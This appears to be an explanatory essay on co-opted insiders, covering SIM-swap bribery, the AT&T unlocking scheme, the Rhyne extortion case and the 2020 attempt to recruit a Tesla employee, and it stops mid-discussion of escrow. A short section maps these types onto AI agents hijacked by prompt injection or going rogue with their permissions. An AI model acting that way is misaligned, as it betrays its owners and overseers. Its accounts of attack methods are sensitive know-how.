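# Co-opted insiders: how outsiders bribe or manipulate people with access, and what this suggests about AI agents

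## What a co-opted insider is

A co-opted insider is a person who has legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or information and knowingly misuses it for an outsider. The recruiter, who is either the outsider or a go-between, may pay, persuade or threaten the insider. Phone-company staff have taken money to move customers' numbers onto attackers' SIM cards. In 2020 a recruiter made an offer to a Tesla employee, and extortion gangs have advertised for insiders.

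The British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) noted in *Reducing Insider Risk* that as organisations improve their physical and computer defences, recruiting an insider becomes a more attractive way to get access. A company can't remove insiders' access the way it repairs a software flaw, because staff need that access to do their jobs. Companies now give similar access to AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through tools such as email, databases and account systems. Outsiders can often reach these agents too, by putting text where the agents will read it.

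### Access and authority

CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), long used "insider" only for a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access. Since May 2023 it has applied the word to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. NPSA gave two main reasons for the change: people with legitimate access also cause harm by accident, and most definitions in the research literature are based on access and don't require malice. The broader definition suits the study of recruitment better, because a recruiter usually starts with someone who has done nothing wrong yet. For this purpose, though, it should exclude former employees whose logins no longer work, since they may have knowledge to sell but have no access left to misuse.

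Access means being able to reach a system, and authority means being allowed to change something in it. A hospital clerk who can open patient records but not edit them has access without authority, and so could leak a record but not falsify one. Camp and Williams, of Sandia National Laboratories, quote an International Atomic Energy Agency circular that lists access, authority and knowledge separately when it explains why insiders are dangerous at nuclear sites.

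The difference between access and authority determines how useful an insider is to a recruiter. NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a training course, sorts harmful events into five categories: disclosure or theft of information, sabotage, letting a third party in, "process corruption" (mostly fraud) and violence. Stealing information takes only access. Process corruption usually takes authority, since somebody has to approve the payment or alter the account. When the person making a corrupt change has the authority to make it, the change can look just like an honest one.

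According to the same course, a deliberate insider event needs capability, opportunity and motivation. A recruiter can supply the motivation, such as money, and often the capability, as instructions or software. The recruiter lacks the opportunity, which the insider can provide.

### Three conditions, and what happens without each

A co-opted insider has legitimate access, acts in a way that serves an outside party's aim, and knows that the act is improper. Removing any one of these three conditions gives a related type.

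| Who acts | Legitimate access | Serves an outside party | Knows the act is improper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-opted insider | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-initiated insider | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deceived insider | Yes | Yes | No |
| Infiltrator | In form only | Usually | Yes |
| Outsider with a stolen password | No | Yes | Yes |

These are close to the official British categories. CPNI's *Insider Threat in a Pandemic* (2021) warned employers about people who join to do harm, staff whom a third party coerces or recruits, staff who act on their own initiative, former staff, and "unwitting" insiders such as an employee who opens a phishing email.

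Daniel Rhyne's case involved no outside party. Rhyne was a core infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey, and its in-house expert on virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer). An FBI agent reconstructed what happened in the Justice Department's criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Daniel Rhyne* (2024). On the morning of 9 November 2023, the user of Rhyne's laptop opened a company spreadsheet of passwords, including one for a domain administrator account, which can change settings for every computer and user in an organisation. A hidden virtual machine appeared on the network at about the same time. On 25 November, someone working through that machine logged in to the administrator account and scheduled tasks to delete 13 administrator accounts, change the passwords of 301 users, and change the local administrator passwords that controlled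 254 servers and 3,284 workstations.

That afternoon Rhyne emailed employees from an outside address, with the subject line "Your Network Has Been Penetrated". He demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000, and threatened to shut down 40 servers a day for ten days. He pleaded guilty on 1 April 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, 2026, *Former Employee of National Industrial Company Pleads Guilty to Crimes*) and was sentenced to 32 months in federal prison (Townsend, 2026, *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*).

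Rhyne is a self-initiated insider, since nobody recruited him and the ransom was for himself. His case also shows that someone can have access without authority. His job let him onto the network, and he could access the spreadsheet, but his employer had not authorised him to use the administrator account as he did. The server that checks logins could not detect the unauthorised use because the password was correct.

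The email imitated an attack from outside, and the staff who read it must have thought the afternoon's events were the work of a ransomware gang. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them. Rhyne didn't need ransomware; he used ordinary Windows administration tools. Investigators tied the hidden machine to him because web browsing on his laptop stopped whenever browsing on the hidden machine began, and because door records and cameras showed he was in the building minutes before his account logged in.

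**No knowledge.** Suppose a caller rings a company's help desk, gives the name of a real employee, says they have lost their phone and asks for a new password. The help-desk worker resets it. The worker had the access and authority to do this, and the act served an outsider, but the worker believes they helped a colleague. This is a deceived insider. NPSA's course classes being tricked by an outsider as unintentional and taking a bribe as malicious, and advises different strategies for each. Fear of prison won't deter a person who thinks the act is proper, but a rule that staff must call the employee back on a known number might stop them. A bribed worker would probably just falsely record that they had made the call.

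**No legitimate access.** The condition of legitimate access can fail in two ways. One is infiltration, where someone's access looks legitimate on paper but they took the job in order to misuse it. On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices in a campaign against North Korean IT workers who hold remote jobs at American companies. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes the indictment, in which prosecutors allege that two Americans and ten people in China held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 under stolen or fabricated identities, and collected about $3 million in pay. The employers mailed laptops to American addresses, where helpers kept them running in "laptop farms" so that engineers abroad could work through them and appear to be in the United States.

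The scheme doesn't fit the definition perfectly. Much of its income was wages for work that somebody did, and a person who only draws a salary under a false name deceives the employer but doesn't necessarily misuse its systems. But the Justice Department has linked some North Korean IT workers to data theft and extortion, and Otto reports an FBI advisory on the use of stolen data to demand payment.

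According to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026), the North Koreans pay Americans to appear on camera, sit interviews, take drug tests and host laptops. The North Koreans also discuss where to find people under financial stress. This is much like recruiting a co-opted insider, except that most of these helpers have no access to the employer when the recruiter finds them and instead help to create it.

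An attacker who logs in with a stolen password has no legitimate access. No insider took part if the attacker found the password in an old leak from another website, but a deceived insider did if an employee typed it into a fake login page. The company's logs may show the same valid account and correct password in both cases.

### Two hard cases

A blackmailed employee is a co-opted insider, even though they did not choose the arrangement in the ordinary sense, because all three conditions hold. The employee has access, the act serves the blackmailer, and the employee knows it is wrong (the threat would be unnecessary otherwise). Practitioners classify such cases the same way. *All About MICE*, from ASIS, an association of security professionals, explains the CIA's four headings for what makes a person recruitable: money, ideology, coercion or compromise, and ego. CPNI put coerced and recruited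 staff into a single category, and NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) includes fear or coercion among insiders' motives. Whether the employee is to blame is a separate question, and so is how to prevent such cases. A higher salary would do little for someone who is afraid of exposure, but a safe way to confess early might do a lot. ASIS adds that most recruits have more than one motive, so it is risky to divide real cases too neatly into the paid and the threatened.

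An employee who sells a work password without asking what it is for may not know whether the buyer plans fraud, espionage or a prank. But the third condition concerns the act, not the plan behind it. Selling a work password is improper whatever the buyer does next, and an employee who takes money for one can hardly think otherwise. The seller is therefore a co-opted insider, even though their part ends before the attack begins. If the buyer posed convincingly as a security auditor who pays staff to take part in a test, an employee who believed that would be a deceived insider, despite being paid. Payment is therefore not proof that an insider knew the act was improper, though it is good evidence.

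### How common recruitment is

CPNI based its advice on the Insider Data Collection Study, a review of cases from Britain and overseas. The 2009 and 2013 rounds used the old definition, so they covered only people who exploited their access or intended to, and the study can't be used to estimate how often outsiders deceive honest staff. It is relevant to the difference between infiltrators and other insiders, and NPSA's 2015 guidance draws on it for cases in which employees joined with no malicious intent and changed loyalties later.

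The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, in the United States, keeps a collection of insider incidents. In *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019), it analysed roughly 1,100 malicious insiders and found that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of them (14.0%). It also lists 29 insiders whom competitors recruited or induced, but doesn't state whether these are among the 157. If they are not, the share rises to about 17%.

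More insiders worked with outsiders than were recruited by them. The institute counted 238 (21.3%) who colluded with at least one outsider, including 67 who also colluded with a colleague. At least 81 of the 238 were not classed as recruited. Some of them presumably went looking for a buyer or brought in a friend. They can still be co-opted insiders if they served the outsider's aim, but they made the first approach. Another 683 insiders colluded with nobody, and for 123 the institute could not tell. On these numbers, the typical known case is closer to Rhyne's than to a bribed clerk's, though recruitment is far from rare.

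It is unclear how far to trust the 14%, because the sample consists of US incidents with public records, mostly from federal criminal courts. It leaves out cases that ended in dismissal or settlement, and incidents that employers handled privately, such as by sacking a corrupt clerk. The figures are also from 2019, and the share may have grown since if CPNI is right that better defences push attackers towards recruitment.

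More seriously, any such count includes only the attacks somebody noticed. *Insider Threats*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005), raised this objection to a study of insider attacks and added that a disrupted network is far easier to notice than a theft. Such counts therefore probably miss some recruited insiders, since a clerk who sells customer records disrupts nothing. But recruitment also makes an insider easier to detect, because it involves at least one accomplice, and accomplices keep messages, move money and sometimes talk to the police. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

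Failed approaches are even harder to count. *Economic Espionage*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, reports an experiment in which employees received three messages modelled on real ones from foreign adversaries, each more blatant than the last. The reporting rate was no more than 39%. The employees who stayed silent did not necessarily accept, and many may have just deleted the message. But if real approaches are reported at a similar rate, an employer that relies on its staff to report recruiters would hear of fewer than half of them. So nobody can say with much confidence what fraction of offers succeed.

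### The same terms for AI agents

An AI agent with an account and permissions can also do things its owner never wanted, and the cases again differ by whether an outsider is directing it. A hijacked agent uses its legitimate permissions for an outsider because of what the outsider told or showed it. This can happen through prompt injection, where the agent treats text from an outsider as an instruction. A rogue agent misuses its permissions for its own aims, with no outsider directing it.

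The rogue agent most closely resembles the self-initiated insider. The hijacked agent is harder to match to a human type, because the human types differ in whether the person knows the act is improper, and the definition of a hijacked agent doesn't specify this. The definition includes both an agent that mistakes planted text for a genuine request from its owner and an agent that a stranger talks into doing something its owner has expressly forbidden.

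## Phone-company employees paid to move numbers

Some of the best-documented co-opted insiders are phone-company employees who took money to move customers' numbers to attackers' SIM cards, a fraud known as SIM swapping. The attacker then receives the victim's calls and login codes, and can use them to empty the victim's accounts. Court papers often give the price of a swap and the amount stolen, because prosecutors have to prove what each person did.

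### How a SIM swap works

A SIM is a chip, removable or built into the phone, that identifies a subscriber to the network. The carrier records which SIM goes with each phone number and uses that record to send the number's calls and texts to the phone containing that SIM.

Carriers change these records all the time, because customers lose phones and buy new ones. The customer asks for the change in a store or over the phone. An employee checks the customer's identity, opens the account, enters the serial number of the new SIM and saves the change. Soon afterwards, the number works on the new phone and the old one loses service.

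In a fraudulent swap, the employee makes the same change on the same screen as in a legitimate one, but the customer never asked for it and the new SIM is in an attacker's phone. Jonathan Katz, a manager at a phone company in New Jersey, had permission to change SIM numbers "only at the customer's request", according to the charge in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jonathan Katz* (2024). The company's computers accepted his login and apparently did not check whether a customer had made a request.

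The attacker wants the number because many websites use it to check identity. A site texts a one-time code to the number on file, and the check is meant to confirm that whoever enters the code is holding the owner's phone. The code only proves that the person controls the number, so the attacker can pass the check after a swap.

How much this gives the attacker depends on the site. If the site asks for a password and then a code, the attacker still needs the password, perhaps from an old leak. If the site lets people reset a forgotten password with a texted code, the number alone is enough. Email is a natural place to start, since other sites send their reset links there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International Hacking Group Members Sentenced for SIM Hijacking Conspiracy* describes a gang that used stolen numbers to take over email and cloud storage, and finally accounts at cryptocurrency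 exchanges. Cryptocurrency suits this kind of theft because no bank can reverse the payment. (An authenticator app computes its codes on the phone itself, so a swap doesn't redirect them.)

Meanwhile the victim's phone has no service, and any texted warnings about strange logins go to the attacker too. The employee may have spent a few minutes moving the number, and doesn't need to know who the victim is or what they own.

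### What the employees sold

In 2019 federal prosecutors in Michigan charged six alleged members of a group called The Community with fraud and identity theft. A separate complaint accused three former phone-company workers of helping them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Individuals Connected to a Hacking Group Charged With Online Identity Theft*. Sophos' *Hacking gang stole millions in cryptocurrency via SIM swaps* (2019) reported seven alleged attacks worth more than $2.4 million. By the end of 2021 the Department of Justice put the group's thefts at tens of millions of dollars, and some victims had lost their entire retirement savings.

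All six hackers pleaded guilty. Ricky Handschumacher received 48 months in prison and must repay about $7.7 million. Colton Jurisic received 42 months and must repay about $9.5 million. Reyad Abbas received 24 months and Garrett Endicott received 10. An Irish court sentenced Conor Freeman to three years, and Ryan Stevenson received probation in Connecticut.

That list of sentences covers only the hackers, and the claims below about the three phone-company workers are accusations. Vice's *AT&T Contractors and a Verizon Employee Charged* described them as the first telecom employees to face charges in a SIM-swapping case. Two of them, Jarratt White and Robert Jack, worked in Tucson, Arizona, for a company that AT&T had hired. Prosecutors accused White of taking bribes for 29 swaps that helped the gang steal more than $2 million. They alleged that Jack made 12 swaps in May 2018 and that White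 paid him $585.25. If that is right, White recruited Jack, and the gang got a second insider without having to approach him itself.

The third, Fendley Joseph, had worked for Verizon in California and made no swaps. Prosecutors alleged that he took $3,500 for customers' private information, which the gang used to impersonate those customers and take over their numbers. They linked his help to $100,000 in thefts. On this account, Joseph misused only his access to customer information. Moving the numbers required someone with the authority to do it, presumably a colleague whom a caller deceived by using Joseph's information to pose as the customer.

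Katz's case is better established, because he pleaded guilty in March 2024, but the official accounts of it don't quite match. In the original complaint, *United States of America v. Jonathan Katz* (2021), the FBI agent Molly Pyatt wrote that someone contacted Katz on about 10 May 2021 and offered him $1,000 a swap. According to the complaint, Katz then used his login as a manager to move five customers' numbers between 11 and 19 May. In the later charge, to which he pleaded guilty, the U.S. Department of Justice says he agreed to hand over his username and password for $5,000 and a percentage of the profits, and sent the login details through an encrypted messaging app on about 12 May. But in its announcement of the plea, *Former Telecommunications Company Manager Admits Role in SIM Swapping Scheme* (2024), the department says he admitted swapping the numbers.

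These accounts may all be partly right. The complaint dates the first swap a day before the handover, so Katz could have done one himself and then found it easier to sell the login. Five swaps at $1,000 also come to $5,000. But the two deals are quite different for the recruiter. An employee who makes each swap can refuse the next one or ask for more money, whereas someone with the employee's password can keep making swaps until the company notices. In both cases the company's logs would show Katz's account making the changes.

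Investigators seem to have had little trouble connecting him to the money. He took his pay in Bitcoin through an exchange that held his photograph, social security number and driving licence.

Kenneth Carter, who worked in an AT&T store in Portland, Oregon, sold SIM swaps for about a year and a half from May 2018. According to Daily Tidings' *Former Oregon AT&T Employee Gets Prison After SIM Swaps Drain Nearly $600,000* (2026), he and his accomplices received $1,000 to $2,000 for each. The headline figure matches the $593,963 that the thieves intended to take from three victims. The court ordered Carter to repay $99,528, the amount transferred from one victim's bank account to an account in Portugal. Agents searched his home in November 2019, and AT&T dismissed him soon afterwards. He pleaded guilty in March 2026, and a judge sentenced him that September to 16 months in prison.

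Courts have sometimes been much more lenient. Stephen DeFiore, a phone-company employee in Florida, pleaded guilty over a scheme that targeted at least 19 people, but he avoided prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Phone Company Employee Sentenced to Three Months Probation* (2021) also reports a year of home confinement, which is hard to reconcile with three months of probation, so the three-month figure may be an error.

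Outsiders have allegedly continued to recruit phone-company employees. In November 2025, the Manhattan District Attorney announced the indictment of an alleged ring that included AT&T and T-Mobile employees. Hoodline's *Manhattan DA Charges Alleged SIM-Swapping Syndicate with $435K Telecom Heist* (2025) put the alleged thefts at $435,000.

### Swaps without a bribe

An attacker can also get a number moved by deceiving phone-company staff. The Community sometimes called customer service and posed as the victim. A 2024 indictment of three people from Indiana alleges that members of their group went to stores with forged identity documents. It does not accuse any phone-company employee of wrongdoing.

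The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) alleges that Indigo Graham and Cortez Crawford went to a Verizon store in El Cerrito, California, on 22 December 2023 to take over the phone number of a man who worked at IGM Biosciences, a biotechnology company. Crawford allegedly showed an employee an identity card with the victim's name and his own photograph, and the employee moved the number. Accomplices then allegedly used codes sent to that number to get into the victim's work files and steal company data.

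Prosecutors allege that seven weeks later Graham and Trevon Allen did the same to an employee of Cytek Biosciences, at a Verizon store in Cincinnati. Two days after the swap, an accomplice demanded $9.4 million in cryptocurrency from Cytek to delete the stolen data. So a phone number can be valuable even if its owner has no savings to steal, because it may protect an employer's files.

The store employees in this account are deceived insiders. Deceiving them took work that a bribe makes unnecessary, such as forging cards and travelling to the store. The group allegedly bought card printers, collected victims' names and dates of birth, and travelled across the country to face store staff in person. They also flooded victims' phones with advertisements so that the carrier's real warning would get lost among them. These efforts didn't always succeed. Prosecutors describe the swap Crawford tried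 at the same El Cerrito store a week after the first one only as an attempt, and according to a message from April 2023, Graham had not yet managed a swap on an AT&T phone.

### What a swap costs and what it yields

The prices vary a lot, but they are all low compared with the thefts.

| Insider | What the insider sold | Payment | Linked theft | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29 swaps | Bribes of unstated size | Over $2 million | Accused |
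| Jack | 12 swaps | $585.25 in total, about $49 each | No separate figure | Accused |
| Joseph | Customer information | $3,500 | $100,000 | Accused |
| Katz | Five swaps, or his login | $1,000 a swap, or $5,000 and a share | No figure | Pleaded guilty |
| Carter | Swaps | $1,000 to $2,000 each, perhaps shared | $99,528 repayable; $593,963 intended | 16 months in prison |

White's alleged swaps brought in about $69,000 each on average. If the gang had paid $2,000 for each swap, the top of Carter's range, the 29 swaps would have cost $58,000, or about 3% of the money stolen. Joseph's price was a similar share, 3.5% of the thefts that prosecutors tied to him.

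Losses varied widely around the average, from under $2,000 to over $5 million for individual victims of The Community. The cryptocurrency investor Michael Terpin lost far more in 2018, when a group took over his number and stole tokens worth about $23.8 million, according to The Record's *SIM-swapper gets 18 months, must pay back $20 million*. A recruiter who pays $1,000 for the number of someone with $500 in an account loses money, so it matters a great deal that the recruiter chooses the victim. Court cases probably also overstate how much a typical swap yields, since prosecutors are less likely to pursue one that led to no theft.

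One reason employees sell such valuable access so cheaply is probably that it isn't scarce. Robert Ross, who lost his own number to a swap and now campaigns on the subject, told Vice that carriers have tens of thousands of customer service representatives. If one refuses, the recruiter can message another. A T-Mobile employee told the same outlet that criminals had found him on Instagram and offered $100 per target. The extortion gang Lapsus$ later advertised openly for telecom staff. The employee also sees only a number and a SIM to attach it to, and may not know that the account behind it holds a fortune.

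The bribes are a bad deal for an insider who gets caught. At $1,000 to $2,000 a swap, Carter would have needed between 50 and 100 swaps to cover his restitution. Getting caught is fairly likely once a victim complains, because the carrier can look up which login made the change. AT&T said it had reported White and Jack to law enforcement itself. But nearly seven years passed between the search of Carter's home and his sentence, and such a distant punishment may not deter someone who is offered cash this week. A later section works through the bribe calculation in more detail.

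### The AT&T unlocking scheme

In SIM swapping, the recruiter usually needs an insider, or at least a working login, for every number. Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada, ran a scheme against AT&T from 2012 to 2017 that began in the same way but later mostly did not need an insider or login each time.

Fahd wanted AT&T phones unlocked because people would pay him for it. AT&T sold many phones at a discount or on instalments, and locked them to its own network until the customer had met the terms. An unlocked phone could be used with any carrier. AT&T's call-centre staff could unlock phones for customers who qualified. As with a SIM swap, the bribed employee did a normal part of the job for somebody who wasn't entitled to it.

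In 2012, Fahd contacted an AT&T employee through Facebook and offered "significant sums of money", according to The Verge's *Man who unlocked nearly 2 million AT&T phones gets 12 years*. He later recruited others at a call centre in Bothell, Washington. He sent them the identification numbers of phones, and they used their own logins to unlock the phones. The number he could unlock depended on how many requests a few bribed employees could put through during their shifts.

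In 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made it harder for employees to unlock phones improperly. Fahd responded by hiring a software developer and bribing employees to install malware on AT&T's computers. Early versions collected other employees' login details and information about how the internal system worked. The developer used this to build a program that could submit unlock requests by itself.

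After that, Fahd could unlock phones in bulk from abroad without an employee handling each one. He still needed insiders occasionally. When he had trouble keeping control of the software, he paid employees to plug unauthorised wireless equipment into the call centre's network, which gave him another way in.

Fahd could afford to pay his insiders well because a single installation kept earning money long after they had done it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, he unlocked nearly two million phones and cost AT&T more than $200 million. That is roughly $100 a phone. Prosecutors put the bribes at more than $1 million, of which one employee received $428,500. Those are large sums for call-centre workers, and far more than any SIM swapper in the table is known to have received, but the bribes come to only about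 50 cents a phone.

A judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison in 2021, three times the longest sentence in The Community's case.

The scheme also shows a weakness in AT&T's first response. The new system made it harder for employees to unlock phones improperly, but they could still get software onto the company's computers, and that access turned out to be worth more. Unlocking frauds with inside help have continued elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee of Telecommunications Company Admits to Wire Fraud Conspiracy* reports that Richard Sherman, a former employee of a multinational telecommunications company, pleaded guilty to his part in a separate scheme involving thousands of phones.

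### New rules, and whether they stop a willing employee

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American carriers, adopted rules on SIM changes in November 2023. According to Daily Tidings, carriers must securely authenticate a customer before transferring a number and notify customers when somebody requests a SIM change. Under the FCC's order, carriers also may not rely on easily found personal details, such as a date of birth, to authenticate customers. They must offer customers a free lock on SIM changes, train staff to recognise fraud, and keep records of SIM changes. They must also prevent employees who take customers' calls from opening a caller's account information until the caller has been authenticated.

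It is unclear whether carriers have to follow all of these rules yet. The FCC first told them to comply by 8 July 2024. Days before that date, its staff suspended the deadline without setting a new one, while the White House budget office reviewed the paperwork the rules would create. Whether the rules adopted in 2023 are in force therefore depends on whether the FCC has since announced that the review is finished. Older FCC privacy rules, which require carriers to authenticate customers before giving out call records, have applied throughout.

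If the new rules apply in full, they should help against impostors, who are their main target. Someone who calls with a victim's birthday and address would fail a proper check. A forged identity card is harder to deal with, since a store employee who looks at a good forgery has arguably done what the carrier asked.

The authentication rule stops a bribed employee only if the software enforces it. If the employee confirms the check by ticking a box, a corrupt one will tick it without doing the check. If the system won't change the SIM until someone enters a code just sent to the customer's existing phone, the employee can't make the swap alone. But many genuine customers need a new SIM because they have lost that phone, so the carrier has to allow exceptions, and a recruiter would then pay an employee to grant one. Katz was a manager, and managers can usually approve exceptions.

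The limit on opening customers' accounts has a similar gap. It covers employees handling an incoming call, but a bribed worker with a list of targets doesn't need anyone to call. Whether it would have hindered someone like Joseph depends on whether the carrier's system also blocks account searches when no customer has called.

Notifying the customer works the same way whether the employee is honest or corrupt, but it doesn't stop the swap. The victim has to see the message before losing service and then reach the carrier before the thief reaches the accounts. The Indiana group allegedly flooded victims with advertisements so that they would miss the message. Records of SIM changes help investigators afterwards and may deter an employee who thinks about them, but the earlier cases suggest that carriers could already trace a swap to a login.

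The lock is the most promising measure against a willing employee, provided that employees can't remove it. The large American carriers now offer one. AT&T launched its version in 2025 and told customers that its own employees couldn't make the blocked changes while the lock was on. This takes away the employee's authority over the account instead of adding another step that the employee promises to follow. But customers have to turn the lock on, and most people have probably never heard of it.

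Carriers could also require a second employee to approve any swap made without a code from the old phone, so that a recruiter would have to corrupt two people, or they could hold back texts to a new SIM for a day. Either measure would annoy honest customers who have lost a phone and want to replace it quickly. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can stop accepting texted codes. A thief could still bribe an employee to move a number, but would have much less reason to do so.

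## The 2020 offer to a Tesla employee

In the summer of 2020, a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered an employee of Tesla's battery factory near Reno, Nevada, far more money than the phone-company employees in those court cases had accepted. The Tesla employee reported the offer. Kriuchkov kept negotiating for two more weeks, unaware that the FBI was recording him, so there is an unusually full record of how one recruiter bargained.

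Most of that record is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), a criminal complaint with a sworn statement by the FBI agent Michael Hughes. The complaint refers to Tesla only as "Victim Company A", but Elon Musk soon confirmed that Tesla was the target (Pressman, 2020, *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions*). Hughes relied mainly on the employee's memory for the conversations up to 3 August. From 7 August, he had recordings in Russian, which an FBI translator summarised.

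### The approach

On 16 July 2020 Kriuchkov messaged the employee on WhatsApp to say he was coming to the United States and would like to visit. They had known each other in 2016, and a mutual acquaintance had passed on the employee's number. The employee invited him, but said the visit had to be before 7 August.

Kriuchkov entered the United States on a tourist visa on 28 July. He bought a phone in New York, flew to San Francisco, and on 31 July drove a rented Toyota to a hotel in Sparks, Nevada. That weekend he went with the employee and two of the employee's associates to Emerald Pools, in California, and to Lake Tahoe. He paid for everything, saying he had won money gambling at the hotel. He tried to stay out of photographs. When the group wanted a picture at sunset, he said he would just remember it, but he eventually gave in.

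On Monday 3 August, Kriuchkov took the employee to dinner and then to a bar, where they drank until it closed. He put his phone on top of the employee's and moved both away from them. He said he worked for a "group" that paid employees to install malicious software on their companies' computers, and he offered $500,000, in cash or Bitcoin, for doing this at Tesla. The employee hesitated, so Kriuchkov offered to add some of his own fee. He told the employee to think it over for a few days and to tell nobody.

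### The report and the $1 million

The employee told a manager, who told the site's security officer, who called Charles Finfrock. The security company Nisos identifies Finfrock as Tesla's insider threat program manager. In Nisos' podcast episode *Human Intelligence Recruitment of an Employee to Deliver Ransomware* (2021), Finfrock said he thought the call came on a Monday or Tuesday morning. It was probably Tuesday 4 August, because Kriuchkov had made the offer late on a Monday. Finfrock checked that the employee didn't habitually report odd things, then questioned the security officer, the manager and the employee within a few hours. The company went to the FBI.

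FBI agents were watching by Friday 7 August. Kriuchkov had messaged the employee at about three that morning to ask for a meeting. When the employee made excuses, Kriuchkov replied that he hadn't driven for 12 hours to go without one. They talked in his car outside a petrol station in Reno, and the FBI recorded them with the employee's consent. The employee said the request had been stressful and would take more money. Kriuchkov asked how much, and the employee said $1 million.

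The employee reported an offer of $500,000 and named the $1 million figure days later, while working with the FBI. Finfrock said that the bureau directed the employee's requests for money. Press accounts often wrongly put the higher figure before the employee's report. SecurityWeek wrote that the gang doubled its offer and that the employee informed Tesla even so. In Pressman's account, the employee called the FBI after an offer of $1 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, probably contributed to the error, since it mentions the $1 million but not the $500,000.

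By 18 August, the gang had agreed to pay $1 million, but the employee had gone to Tesla before anyone mentioned that sum. The judge who later sentenced Kriuchkov also put the offer at $500,000, according to the Associated Press' *Russian to be deported after failed Tesla ransomware plot* (2021). The $1 million is evidence of how much the gang was willing to pay, or to pretend it would pay, but not of how much this employee would have turned down.

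### The technical plan

The employee was to bring the malware into Tesla's network, either on a USB stick or by opening an email attachment. The malware would copy company data to the gang. To distract Tesla's security staff, the gang would launch a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with junk traffic. Kriuchkov said the staff would think they had stopped an attack. Afterwards the gang would threaten to publish the data unless Tesla paid. An associate of Kriuchkov's told the employee that the infected computer had to stay on for six to eight hours, about one shift.

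Newspapers called this a ransomware plot. The complaint describes only a plan to steal data and threaten to publish it, but Finfrock recalled that the gang also meant to encrypt Tesla's files and charge for unlocking them.

Using an email attachment would have protected the employee. Finfrock pointed out that opening it would have looked like an accidental click, so the company's investigators might have mistaken a co-opted insider for a deceived one. Kriuchkov also promised that the gang's technicians would make the malware impossible to trace to the employee. He said they could even make it look like a colleague's work if there was someone the employee wanted "to teach a lesson".

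The employee didn't have a technical job or any special privileges on the network. Finfrock guessed that the gang made this choice because Kriuchkov already knew the employee and because anyone at the factory could physically reach a computer. Kriuchkov said the employee would also have to explain the network's authorisations and procedures, and that the malware would be written specially for Tesla, which would take ten to twelve days.

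This makes technical sense because malware usually starts on one computer with the permissions of the person who ran it. If the valuable files are elsewhere, it has to reach them without setting off the company's security software, and an outsider writing it has to guess what will block it. Finfrock's example was that the gang needed to know whether Tesla blocked USB sticks, whether the employee could get around the block, and, if not, whether an email would get through. Almost any employee could find that out, but it is less clear how well a non-technical employee could have described the rest of the network. Kriuchkov couldn't have helped much, since he admitted that he didn't understand the technical part very well. He planned to leave the employee a phone so the gang's specialists could ask their questions directly.

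### The gang's budget

Kriuchkov also told the employee how the gang would divide the money. These claims come from a criminal who was trying to recruit the employee, and nobody has confirmed them.

| Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| The gang's leader | $2,000,000 |
| The employee | $1,000,000 |
| Writing the malware | $250,000 |
| Kriuchkov | $250,000 |
| Not accounted for | $500,000 |
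| **Expected from Tesla** | **$4,000,000** |

The unexplained $500,000 may have been for the other members. Kriuchkov mentioned several, including a hacker who supposedly held a senior job at a Russian government bank.

His own fee started at $500,000, the same as the employee's. On 7 August he said he would give up $300,000 to $450,000 of it, keeping as little as $50,000. The employee would then have received up to $950,000 at no extra cost to the gang. On 18 August he said that the gang had agreed to pay the employee $1 million and had cut his fee to $250,000. If that is true, half of the employee's $500,000 increase came from his fee and half from the gang.

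A bribe of $1 million would have been a quarter of the expected ransom, whereas the SIM swappers' bribes came to roughly 3% of what they stole. One likely reason is that phone-company clerks are easy to replace, but Kriuchkov's gang may have had only one acquaintance inside the factory. Another possibility is that the gang agreed to a high price because it didn't intend to pay.

The gang had a motive to cheat the employee. It promised to pay the employee after the malware went in, whether or not Tesla paid a ransom. The employee, the malware and Kriuchkov would together cost $1.5 million, so with an expected ransom of $4 million, the gang needed a 37.5% chance of being paid to break even. Not paying the employee would lower that to 12.5%. Kriuchkov said companies pay because it is easier than fighting, but also that they usually bargain. One victim had supposedly paid $4 million after a demand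 for $6 million, and only one had ever paid in full.

### Who pays first

No court enforces a contract to commit a crime, so the gang could refuse to pay the $1 million after the employee installed the malware, or the employee could take the money first and do nothing. The two sides discussed this openly on 7 August, when the employee asked for $50,000 in advance. Kriuchkov called that reasonable, though he had only $10,000 with him, and asked what would stop the employee from taking the money and disappearing. The employee answered that the gang would surely find some way to apply pressure.

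Kriuchkov returned to Reno on 16 August. The next day he proposed escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the job is done. He said the gang never paid insiders in advance but had used something called "Exploit" for escrow. He then phoned an associate abroad, who confirmed that the gang could deposit the money with a website beforehand.

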